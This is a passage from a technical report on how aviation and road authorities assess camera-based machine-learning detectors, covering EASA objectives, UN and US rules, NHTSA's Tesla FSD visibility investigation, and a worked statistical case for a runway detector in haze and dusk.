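No method can cover "the whole ODD" for a camera, because every sweep or proof starts from particular images and the domain contains endless others. The applicant can realistically offer a statistical claim for each cell, for example that on at least 95% of similar approaches, the network's runway box stays correct under every tested change of brightness. The applicant needs to agree with the authority early on this interpretation and on the number of approaches per cell.

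Under LM-16, the final completeness check, stability tests must cover the whole ODD, but performance tests need to cover only "all pairs of ODD parameters". Counting impossible combinations, the pedestrian grid described earlier has 720 cells but only 143 pairs of states, and a few dozen well-chosen cells would contain every pair. Those tests could include low sun with haze, haze with drops on the lens, and low sun with drops, but never all three at once, so a detector that fails only when the three coincide would pass. An applicant who tests by pairs should therefore add the triple combinations that seem dangerous on physical grounds.

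### Adverse conditions: LM-13

LM-13 is the objective most relevant to weather. EASA asks for verification of robustness in adverse conditions and names snow and fog as examples for computer vision. It doesn't specify the thickness of the fog or the distance to the runway, so tests in thin haze could be presented as tests in fog unless the ODD gives a visibility in metres.

The objective also covers two further kinds of test:

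- Out-of-distribution tests use conditions outside those the network was designed for. If the ODD excludes fog, fog belongs here. EASA gives no pass criterion, but since it separately requires the component to detect such inputs, the sensible test is whether the monitor raises an alert in time.
- "Adversarial" tests are cases that don't come from the requirements but may still upset the network. This is broader than the usual meaning of an attacker's calculated pattern.

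EASA considers formal methods promising, though still limited to local results. It suggests using them to find inputs that make the network fail, then adding those inputs to the training data. This may well improve the network, but the applicant has to repeat the tests for LM-12 and LM-13 afterwards.

### Reused networks and new airports

EASA specifies which objectives apply again when developers adapt an existing system. If a function approved for one airport is moved to another, the data objectives and LM-04 to LM-14 apply to the new domain. A runway detector with good results in Zurich therefore needs new evidence for Reykjavík. If the same network is moved to a different aircraft computer, the implementation objectives apply again but the learning objectives do not.

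A developer using a ready-made network can rely on the supplier's documents for several objectives, including LM-04, LM-07 and LM-11. If the documents are insufficient, the developer has to meet the objectives directly. That could be impossible for a detector downloaded from the internet, because analysing how training varies requires the original training data.

### CoDANN and MLEAP

Many of these ideas come from two joint projects between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing flight software. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) describes both.

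The 2019–2020 project used visual landing guidance as its example. It produced the W-shaped process, examined what theory can guarantee about generalisation, and proposed a way to include a neural network in a safety assessment. EASA's statement that generalisation bounds for large networks are often too loose comes from this project.

The 2020–2021 project turned to detecting other aircraft by camera and covered matters that the landing project had left out, above all how to preserve a performance guarantee when a network moves from the development computers to the aircraft. Cima and colleagues also treat checking that inputs match the intended distribution as essential for any guarantee on unseen data. They correct a misleading description in the landing report, explaining that the test set should play no part in the cycle of training and adjustment and that testing several networks on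 it needs careful control.

Both reports analyse methods rather than grant approval. Daedalean's staff co-wrote them using the company's own systems as examples, so the reports are better evidence of what a developer finds workable than of whether the resulting systems are safe.

EASA left several gaps in Issue 2 for a research project called MLEAP to fill, including the means of compliance for bounds and for adverse conditions. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) appeared two months later. Over two years, Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis tried methods on three tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding dents and lightning damage on aircraft, and keeping drones clear of other aircraft.

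The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that influence whether a dataset is complete and representative. None of the tools it tested could isolate even a few of these factors, and all gave "fuzzy" information that an expert had to interpret. The consortium recommends using the ODD to specify the data in advance, then using the trained network's behaviour to find what is missing. A developer who follows this advice should use validation images, not test images, to look for gaps.

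The MLEAP Consortium warns that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with real generalisation. An applicant who used such a measure to choose between two networks would tend to pick the one that generalises worse. The other pitfalls it lists are more familiar, such as splitting the data poorly or choosing an unsuitable performance measure.

For robustness, the consortium distinguishes changes to pixels, to the domain, to objects, to the scene and to the whole scenario. These categories help show what a test plan misses. For example, a brightness sweep changes only pixels, so it does not cover a scene change such as a truck parked across the runway. But none of the three tasks involves finding a runway in bad weather. Damage detection, the only task with camera images, had a target of 95% accuracy, far short of what a level C failure rate requires. MLEAP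 therefore gives applicants a choice of methods, but no tested method for fog or darkness.

### The legal standing of each text

| Text | Date | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Special Condition SC-AI-01 | 2022 | Applies to a project if EASA includes it in that project's certification requirements |
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | March 2024 | Guidance, not law |
| NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Proposed rules |
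| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 3 | 3 June 2026 | Draft guidance, open for comment until 12 August 2026 |
| Second NPA | Planned for 2026 | Will connect the proposed rules to existing aviation law |

A special condition sets requirements for a new feature of a particular product when existing certification rules don't cover it. The concept paper isn't binding by itself, but EASA can bring parts of it into a project through a certification review item, a formal record of a question to be settled with the applicant. EASA also warns that following the paper doesn't guarantee approval.

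A Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) is a step towards binding rules. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and intends it as a common framework for AI in all areas of aviation. The consultation was planned to last three months, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that a second NPA will link this general framework to the existing rules for each area. EASA's September 2026 overview of its work lists only NPA 2025-07.

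Proposed Issue 3 (EASA, 2026) mainly widens the scope to include reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), symbolic AI (explicit rules and logic) and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. Issue 2 already covered camera detectors trained on labelled images. At the start of a project, the developer of such a detector should still agree with EASA which text and which version of each objective apply, because EASA can change both before the rules are final.

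### ED-324/ARP6983 and the FAA

EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are jointly writing the planned industry standard, which EUROCAE numbers ED-324 and SAE numbers ARP6983. Their committee includes companies, authorities and universities. The standard's first ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. As of August 2025, the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication that June.

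The standard's first issue covers only networks that are trained on labelled data and don't change in service, up to level C. This matches EASA's limit for aircraft. For air traffic control software, the draft goes one level higher than EASA will initially accept, so EASA could still refuse software that follows the standard.

SAE International and EUROCAE take two positions that are hard to combine. They treat a deployed network as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They also say that safety in machine learning involves meeting performance thresholds and accepting some errors. A detector with a permitted miss rate of 2% can therefore miss a runway and still count as correct, whereas the same miss in conventional software would be a bug. Because these misses won't be listed as software faults, the safety assessment has to count them as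 normal behaviour.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been less specific than EASA. In a March 2024 briefing, the FAA (2024) described current industry standards as better suited to traditional software and called for amendments to cover AI. It would still certify newly developed AI under its existing software process. That August, the FAA (2024) released an AI safety roadmap. Because a roadmap describes work to be done, it doesn't give developers a list of objectives comparable to LM-01 to LM-16, so ED-324/ARP6983 could matter more in the United States.

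### Image-based systems so far

EASA's concept paper includes several camera systems as examples, including Daedalean's landing guidance and an automatic taxiing system studied with Boeing. EASA applied its objectives to these systems only in part, to see whether the objectives were workable. These examples don't show that EASA would approve a detector for use in fog or at night.

A first system might be narrow in scope. For example, *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, a case study from the Technical University of Munich's Institute of Flight System Dynamics, specifies a network that reads the red and yellow signs beside runways and taxiways. The network has to work "under normal lighting conditions and with clear visibility", respond within half a second, and reach a precision of at least 95%.

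Limiting the domain to clear visibility is a legitimate way to avoid the hardest tests, but "normal lighting" isn't defined in lux, so an assessor can't tell whether it includes dusk. The precision requirement also needs a minimum detection rate, because a network that finds only 20 of 100 signs and reads 19 of them correctly has a precision of 95% despite missing 80.

The network receives images of only 128 by 128 pixels. If such an image covered a 60-degree view, a sign 2 m wide and 50 m away would be four or five pixels across, too small to read. The developer would have to crop the camera image around the sign first or accept a much shorter range. Cropping adds another component that can fail in poor light, and any sign it misses has to count as a miss for the whole system.

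## What road authorities ask for

An aircraft's detector has to satisfy an authority before the aircraft enters service, but whether a car's detector has to do so before the car is sold depends on the country. The European Union and Japan use type approval, in which a manufacturer submits each new vehicle type, with the evidence for it, to an authority and can't sell the vehicle until the authority approves it. Countries that apply the same UN regulation accept each other's approvals, so a manufacturer can enter many markets with one set of evidence.

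The United States has no such step. The manufacturer itself certifies that a vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can check the certification afterwards and order a recall if it finds a safety defect.

Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, is a recent example. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that Tesla certified the car and put a small number into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. That same day, NHTSA opened an audit of the technical data behind the certification. Among other things, NHTSA is asking how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards don't apply to the Cybercab.

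No US federal standard limits a detector's miss rate, so an American carmaker can sell a camera-based system without showing anyone how it performs in fog. The regulator may not ask for those results until after a crash. Under type approval, the authority asks before the vehicle is sold, but it must judge evidence about conditions that few vehicles of that type have yet driven in.

### UN and EU rules

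Four texts matter most for camera-based driving.

| Text | What it covers | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Cars that keep their lane and distance by themselves on motorways, while the driver may look away | In force since 2021, extended to 130 km/h in 2023 |
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver assistance that steers and brakes under the driver's constant supervision | In force since 2024 |
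| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles, at first only in small series | In force since 2022 |
| UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems in general, in cars, vans, trucks, buses and light four-wheelers | Approved in June 2026, not yet in force |

Regulation 157 deals with weather mainly through detection distance. A system limited to 60 km/h must detect objects at least 46 m ahead. The manufacturer needs a strategy for weather that shortens this range, such as slowing down, refusing to switch on, or handing control back to the driver. After asking the driver to take over, the car must normally keep driving for at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop by itself. The regulation doesn't state how thick the fog may be before the system has to react. In fog with an optical range of 100 m, a pedestrian 46 m away keeps about a quarter of their contrast, and the authority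 must decide whether the manufacturer has shown that this is enough.

Under Regulation 171, the driver remains responsible throughout. The manufacturer describes the system's limits, and the system has to warn the driver when it detects that it has reached one. The regulation also forbids the manufacturer to describe the system in a way that misleads customers about what it can do.

The EU regulation requires an operational design domain (ODD) that covers rain, snow, fog, time of day and light intensity. It lets manufacturers use simulation as evidence only if they show that the simulator is credible, and requires them to report safety-relevant events once the vehicles are in use.

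UN Regulation 185 is the first UN text to cover automated driving in general. According to the United Nations (2026), the draft reached the Secretary-General on 28 July 2026 and will count as adopted unless enough countries object within six months. It therefore can't take effect before late January 2027. In *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, Connected Automated Driving expected it to take effect about a month after the June vote, which conflicts with the six-month objection period. The last changes to the text before the vote, listed on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, mostly concerned numbering.

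The UN forum approved a parallel Global Technical Regulation that countries without type approval, such as the United States, can write into their own law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises what it requires of a manufacturer:

- a safety management system, meaning documented procedures and responsibilities for safety within the company;
- tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads;
- a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system can drive safely;
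- monitoring and reporting after the vehicles are on the road.

How much fog testing is enough depends on how authorities interpret such requirements. A UN working group was due to consider a document on this in September 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) aims to explain what evidence to provide and to help authorities apply the rules consistently. A developer who needs approval for a foggy city should agree on the number of foggy recordings with the authority before collecting them.

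Monitoring in service can overlook a detector's misses when they don't lead to a collision. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, manufacturers will have to report "critical and significant occurrences" and fit vehicles with a data recorder. A collision is easy to recognise in such records. But if the detector misses a pedestrian who steps back onto the kerb in time, the record may contain no detection box, braking or reportable event. To find such misses, the manufacturer has to search ordinary recordings, for example by comparing the camera's boxes with lidar data or with later frames in which the pedestrian is closer.

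### ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

The regulations leave the manufacturer to work out how to argue that a detector is safe. Three standards help, but none sets a permitted miss rate.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm from a system that works as designed but not well enough. An engineer starts from a triggering condition, such as the sun 10 degrees above the horizon and straight ahead, then identifies the weakness it exposes (saturated pixels) and the hazard that follows (the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian). The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Testing and road trials reveal unknown hazardous scenarios, and the developer then removes the hazard by improving the system or restricting its use.

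Nobody can list the scenarios that are still unknown, so the developer has to argue statistically that they are rare. If 3,000 independent drives reveal no new triggering condition, the rule of three supports a claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar drives would reveal one. The claim doesn't cover drives in a different climate.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this thinking to machine learning. It sets out safety requirements for the dataset itself. The developer derives these requirements from the hazards, then checks and maintains them. If the analysis identifies low sun on a wet road as a triggering condition, the developer has to be able to trace it to particular training and test images. Without this link, a team can analyse hazards thoroughly and still train on whatever images are available.

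UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the whole safety case. It lists topics that the argument must address, and requires an independent assessment and that the developer track indicators that would show the argument to be wrong. Suppose a safety case assumes that vehicles encounter fog with an optical range below 100 m on 1% of drives. If the fleet later encounters it on 3%, the overall failure rate in the safety case is no longer valid, even if no vehicle has crashed. UL 4600 is for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it doesn't directly fit driver assistance.

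### Pass-or-fail tests with dummies

In 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. As issued, it gave manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. The car must avoid touching a pedestrian dummy that crosses the road, stands in it or walks along it. The car's test speed goes up to 65 km/h when the dummy is walking along the road. Some of these tests take place in the dark, with low beams and with high beams. Two other tests check that the car doesn't brake for a steel plate in the road or for a gap between parked cars.

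The standard defines daylight as at least 2,000 lux and darkness as at most 0.2 lux. It has no pedestrian test between these levels, which leaves out dusk and most lit streets. The road must be dry, and testers don't run the tests in rain, fog or smoke, or towards a low sun. Of the 540 condition cells in the pedestrian grid, the tests cover essentially two, a clear day and a clear night without street lights.

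Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, has tested braking for pedestrians at night since 2018. In its standard crossing test, an adult dummy crosses at 5 km/h in front of a car travelling at up to 60 km/h. The car earns points for how well it avoids or softens the impact. These points count towards a star rating, so a car can score badly in the dark and make up the points in other tests.

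The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, added a night test of pedestrian braking in 2022. Cars approached an adult crossing the road at 12 and 25 mph, and an adult walking along it at 25 and 37 mph. Only 4 of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating. That year, IIHS researcher Jessica Cicchino also compared real crashes of cars with and without pedestrian braking. The systems reduced pedestrian crashes by about 27% overall, but she found no benefit on dark roads without street lights.

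IIHS then varied the pedestrian dummy's clothing in tests reported in early 2025. Three cars drove at 25 mph towards the dummy as it crossed in the dark, wearing black clothes, a reflective jacket, or reflective strips like those on a road worker's uniform. Across all runs, a Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% and a Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while a Subaru Forester avoided it in every run but one. Reflective clothing, which makes a person easier for drivers to see, interfered with the Honda and Mazda systems. Three models are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but the result shows that clothing should be a separate parameter in night tests.

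The motoring organisation AAA found pedestrian braking ineffective at night in all four cars it tested in 2019. In daylight at 20 mph, the cars avoided an adult crossing the road in 40% of runs. In 2021 AAA tested braking for a stopped car while spraying water onto the windscreen to simulate rain. The test cars hit the stopped car in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. The spray did not reproduce rain falling between the car and the target, or reflections from a wet road, so performance in real rain might be worse.

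### From a few scenarios to a whole domain

A major advantage of dummy tests over a miss rate calculated from images is that they test the whole system, from the lens to the brakes. If the detector finds the dummy but the tracker takes half a second to confirm it, the car hits the dummy and fails. A failure is strong evidence that something is wrong, and another laboratory can repeat the test and compare two cars fairly.

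A pass supports a much weaker conclusion. If a car avoids the dummy in all of 10 independent runs, the result shows with 95% confidence only that its failure rate in such runs is below 26%. Even a thousand runs would cover only one dummy, one set of clothes and one stretch of road.

Manufacturers also know the scenarios in advance. They can record the official dummy at the official speeds and adjust the detector until it passes, much as a developer overfits to a test set by repeatedly checking the results and changing the model. An authority can reduce this problem by publishing ranges for clothing, light and walking speed, then choosing the exact values on the day of the test.

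### Tesla's driver assistance in reduced visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver must supervise and be ready to take over. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, a run-time monitor meant to detect when the cameras' view is no longer good enough and warn the driver.

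On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD that covered about 2.4 million vehicles. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD switched on. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another caused an injury.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, numbered EA26002. According to Transport Topics, this stage could provide the basis for a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, with six more incidents still to be analysed.

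The alleged defect had also become more specific, changing from a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility in 2024 to the monitor's failure to detect a degraded camera view and warn the driver in 2026. The 2026 allegation is probably easier to establish, because NHTSA has to show that the view was poor and that the driver received no useful warning, but doesn't have to settle how far a camera should see in fog.

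In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor either didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The monitor therefore failed together with the detector, whose failures it is meant to catch.

Tesla started work on an improved monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla concluded that the improved version might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 Tesla said publicly that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. When NHTSA (2026) closed the first stage of the case, it still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

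The nine crashes are good evidence that the monitor can fail in ordinary glare and dust, but working out how often it fails requires test data. The crashes are a selected sample, because when the monitor warns the driver in time there is usually no crash to report. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

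### The July 2026 information request

NHTSA asked for such data on 2 July 2026. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) contains 24 requests, and several of them match the evidence that an authority would want before approving a detector:

- Which visibility conditions FSD can recognise, which make it hand over to the driver, and which it can't recognise at all.
- The greatest distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, with the visibility or fog density where Tesla knows it.
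- The time from when an obscured area comes into view until the system recognises it, until it alerts the driver, and until it disengages.
- For two versions of the monitor, the sizes of the training, validation and test sets, the number of examples with fog, glare and dust, the thresholds, and the counts of correct and false alerts and of misses.
- Changes since April 2023 to reduce false alarms and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused more misses.

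In the letter, NHTSA also asks for the tests behind Tesla's 2024 decision to change the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime. It also asks about an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras. The document isn't public, and the title alone doesn't show what Tesla knew.

Another request quotes 15 public statements and asks whether they are accurate. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". An ODD of "all conditions" would include every cell in the grid, so Tesla would need evidence for each.

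Even complete answers would leave gaps. NHTSA asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust each dataset contains, but doesn't ask for the monitor's misses by condition. A monitor that recognised 950 of 1,000 foggy scenes and 10 of 50 dusty ones would have an overall detection rate of 91%, despite missing four fifths of the dusty scenes. NHTSA also requests monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not mileage in poor visibility, so it couldn't calculate a crash rate in fog from those figures.

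Darkness is largely outside the investigation. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle can't clear, and notes that headlights may clear darkness and wipers may clear general rain. This definition is reasonable for a case about glare and dust, but headlights light only part of the scene, and night was the worst condition for every detector that Mahin and colleagues tested. A recall could fix the alleged defect completely without reducing missed detections on ordinary dark roads.

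### Tesla's answer and the status in December 2026

Tesla had until 12 August to reply. Failing to answer fully could cost it up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) shows that Tesla asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the 24 requests and NHTSA agreed the next day. Those eight, now due on 23 September, include the crash details, the "Radar Saves Us" material and the changes to reduce false braking. The datasets, error counts and detection distances were still due in August.

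No public version of Tesla's answers had appeared by early December 2026. NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

Tesla may have given a full answer confidentially. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that one of Tesla's earlier responses in this case was confidential in its entirety, so no public version exists. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (March 2026) also asked NHTSA to withhold marked information about eight reported incidents.

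Approval before sale doesn't make the evidence public either. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that the Dutch file on Tesla's system is sealed. An approval authority can examine the fog results, but outside researchers can't check its judgement unless it or the manufacturer publishes the results.

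## A worked case: judging the evidence for a runway detector

This case is fictional because approval files are rarely public. A developer has approval for a camera system that helps an aircraft land in clear daylight, and now wants to extend that approval to haze and dusk. The task and the published research are real, but every figure about the applicant and its detector is invented.

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a system works. A detector draws a box around the runway. The software crops the image to that box, looks for the runway's corners inside it, and calculates the aircraft's position from them.

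### LARD and LARD 2.0

The best-known public images for this task come from *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023). Ducoffe and colleagues placed a virtual camera at random points in the cone of air that landing aircraft fly through, from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles out, and rendered each view with Google Earth Studio. Once a person has marked a runway's four corners on the map, software can project them into any number of images, so labelling takes almost no work. The training set has 14,433 images of 32 runways, and the test set has about 2,200 synthetic images of 79 runways. Only 103 images are real, and the team took these from videos of landings and labelled them by hand.

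LARD's main task covers only clear daylight without clouds or rain. Even so, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* found that only 64% of the training images were inside the approach cone, which is part of the stated domain. The small YOLO detector in that study missed 22% of the runways in LARD's synthetic test images.

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) provides about 110,000 images of 260 busy airports, drawn from three satellite map services and two flight simulators, X-Plane and Flight Simulator. Half of the airports are for training and half for testing. A detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on X-Plane and poorly on the other four sources, while training on all five gave the best average result. A detector that fails on new artificial sources should not be assumed to work on images from a real camera.

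The selection of images probably makes the test easier too. Bougacha and colleagues started with the 300 busiest airports, dropped those with poor imagery, and then discarded pictures with missing or badly degraded runway markings, even though a detector used for real landings has to work on runways with worn paint.

Neither LARD paper reports how well a detector performs on the real images. Zouzou and colleagues tested on all 2,315 LARD test images together and reported an mAP of 97 to 98. But a detector that missed the runway in all 103 real images could still find 95.6% of the runways in that set, so the score is very weak evidence of how well a detector works on real landings.

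For roads, *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026) directly compared three versions of YOLO26 on real images. The version trained on everyday photographs drew boxes with an average IoU of 0.80. Training on simulated images lowered this to 0.54, and further training that included 500 real images raised it to 0.89. Those 500 images came from the same dataset as the test images, which probably explains part of the gain.

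LARD 2.0 keeps the restriction to good weather because some of its sources can't render anything else. The applicant therefore has to record its own images in haze and at dusk.

### The claim

The applicant divides its new domain into 24 condition cells:

- Light, 3 states: day with the sun outside the image, day with a low sun inside it, dusk.
- Haze, 4 states: optical range above 20 km, 10 to 20 km, 5 to 10 km, 3 to 5 km.
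- Runway surface, 2 states: dry, wet.

A runway 2,500 m away keeps 47% of its contrast at an optical range of 10 km, 22% at 5 km and 8% at 3 km. Splitting the haze this finely is worthwhile because a single "hazy" cell could hide a large drop in performance. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, a drone detector lost 96% of its mAP between clear air and the thickest artificial fog, with much of the loss between light and moderate fog.

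The claim is that the detector misses the runway in fewer than 1% of approaches in each of the 24 cells, with 95% confidence that this holds for all of them together. An approach counts as missed if the detector goes more than one second without a correct box between 2,500 m and 280 m from the runway.

The applicant counts approaches rather than images because guidance has to last for the whole descent. *PASS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that LARD's separate images can't support an analysis of a continuous approach.

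The definition of a correct detection also needs care. If the box cuts off a corner of the runway, the next stage can't find that corner. The detectors tested by Zouzou and colleagues scored 97 and 98 mAP under the usual overlap rule, but only about 1 when a correct box also had to contain the whole runway. Enlarging every box by a margin, calculated from separate images to enclose at least 70% of runways, raised this to between 53 and 57. The applicant counts a box as correct only if it contains the whole runway and has an IoU of at least 0.5, which rules out excessively large boxes.

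Dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among 24 cells gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05/24)}{\ln(0.99)} \approx 614$$

independent approaches per cell without a miss, or about 14,700 in all. Rounding up, the applicant records 615 in each.

That is far more than published studies typically use. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn, 2026) uses a private Airbus collection of real landing images, taken by day and night in varied weather, and correctly keeps the training, validation and test airports separate. The test set has 683 images but only 38 approaches, and a perfect result on 38 approaches would only support a miss rate below about 8%. The whole collection has 308 approaches, half of what the applicant needs for one cell.

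Rare cells account for most of the data-collection effort. If one landing in 2,000 is at dusk, in the thickest haze and on a wet runway, a fleet that records 400 landings a day needs more than eight years to collect 615 such landings. The applicant can save time by flying to places where haze is common, but the approaches must still come from many airports and many separate days.

The plan would also probably reject a detector that misses only one approach in 10,000, which has a 23% chance of getting through all 24 cells without a miss. If the plan instead allowed up to two misses per cell from the start, with about 1,030 approaches in each, it would support the same claim and this detector would almost certainly pass.

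### The test results

The table gives the number of missed approaches out of 615 in each cell.

| Light | Runway | Above 20 km | 10 to 20 km | 5 to 10 km | 3 to 5 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, sun outside the image | Dry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Wet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Day, low sun in the image | Dry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Wet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dusk | Dry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Wet | 0 | 0 | 0 | **11** |

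The detector passed in 23 cells and failed in one, where it missed 1.8% of approaches. It returned no box in ten of the 11 misses and drew a box around a taxiway in the other.

For the stability tests, the applicant takes one image from each of 240 approaches, ten per cell. The detector's box is correct in every image before the brightness is changed. In recordings, brightness rarely changes by more than 6% between frames, so the applicant varies each image's brightness by up to 6% in both directions. The confidence threshold is 0.60.

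| Score before the sweep | Runways | Lost their box at some setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.65 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.65 to 0.70 | 17 | 1 |
| Above 0.70 | 214 | 0 |

The flips occur close to the threshold, as expected. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 would remove them but invalidate the main test, so the applicant checks the original recordings instead. Outside the failing cell, the longest gap in detection is 0.4 seconds, within the one second that the claim allows.

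The applicant also runs a verifier on the same 240 images, covering every brightness change up to 2%. It proves that the box stays correct in 151 images, finds a counterexample in 3 and runs out of time on 86. An assessor should count those 86 as unproved. If the images are independent, the result supports the claim that at least 57% of similar images, drawn equally from the cells, are provably stable.

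Distance from the runway affects the proof rate more than that one figure shows. The verifier finished the proof for 71 of the 80 images taken nearest the runway, but only 26 of the 80 taken farthest away. Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern along a simulated approach. For a brightness shift of 0.002, they could guarantee an IoU of only 0.34 in an image taken far from the runway. An applicant who picks only close images can therefore report a much better proof rate for the same network.

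### Exclude, monitor and restate

Retraining might fix the failing cell, but it would produce a new network and require repeating all 24 tests, so the applicant decides to exclude the cell for now.

The aircraft can't reliably tell whether the runway is wet, so the applicant also has to exclude the dry cell with the same light and haze as the failed wet cell, even though the detector passed there. That leaves 22 cells. The 95% confidence still holds because the applicant had already divided the chance of error among all 24. Recalculating with 22 after seeing the results would be wrong.

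A monitor now has to detect when the aircraft is about to leave the domain. It calculates the sun's height from the time and position, and combines the visibility reported by the airport with the contrast in the image. The airport measures visibility along the ground, while the camera looks down through the haze at an angle, so the two can differ. To allow for this, the monitor raises an alert at dusk when the reported visibility falls below 6 km rather than 5 km.

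The applicant collects 40 further approaches on which the detector failed in thick haze at dusk. The monitor alerts in time on all 40, which supports a claim that it catches at least 92% of such failures. It also raises a false alert on 12 of 600 approaches inside the domain. Testing the monitor separately is worthwhile because Schweighofer and colleagues list the lack of a separate evaluation for input checks as a typical mistake in their audits.

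It supports no claim about failures in the other 22 cells, though, because the detector had none there on which to test the monitor.

The aircraft may also fly some distance into thick haze before the crew responds, so the applicant should add images from just beyond the limit to the next version's training set. Bougacha and colleagues tried this with the approach cone. A detector trained only on runways inside the cone found 57% of those just outside it. Adding runways from just outside the cone to the training set raised this to 95%.

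The restated claim is limited to daylight with an optical range of at least 3 km and dusk with a range of at least 5 km. It is that the detector misses the runway in fewer than 1% of approaches in each remaining cell, and that a monitor warns the crew when haze at dusk becomes too thick.

### From a 1% miss rate to the aircraft

Failing on one approach in 100 would be far too often if the camera were the only guidance. Even at level C, the highest that EASA will initially accept, failures should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. If each flight lasts two hours and ends in one approach, that allows one failure in 50,000 approaches, so the detector's proven limit is 500 times the allowed rate.

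Multiplying the miss rate over successive frames does not close the gap, because misses on the same approach can share a cause. Suppose haze hides the runway completely on one approach in 100 and the detector works perfectly on the other 99. The detector misses 1% of frames, and the chance of missing three in a row is also 1%, because it misses every frame on the hazy approach. Multiplying 1% by itself three times gives one in a million, which is too low by a factor of 10,000.

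In general, let $w_c$ be the share of approaches in condition $c$ and $p_c$ the miss rate per frame in that condition. Even if frames are independent within each condition, the chance of missing $n$ frames in a row is

$$\sum_c w_c\,p_c^{\,n} \;\ge\; \Big(\sum_c w_c\,p_c\Big)^{n}$$

The right-hand side is the applicant's shortcut. It equals the left-hand side only if the miss rate is the same in every condition. The miss rate varies with conditions, which is why the testing is done in cells.

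A sensor that haze doesn't affect helps much more than extra frames. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) describes landing cameras as a backup for satellite navigation and for the instrument landing system, which guides aircraft by radio beams. The relevant calculation is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{camera fails}) \times P(\text{radio fails} \mid \text{camera fails})$$

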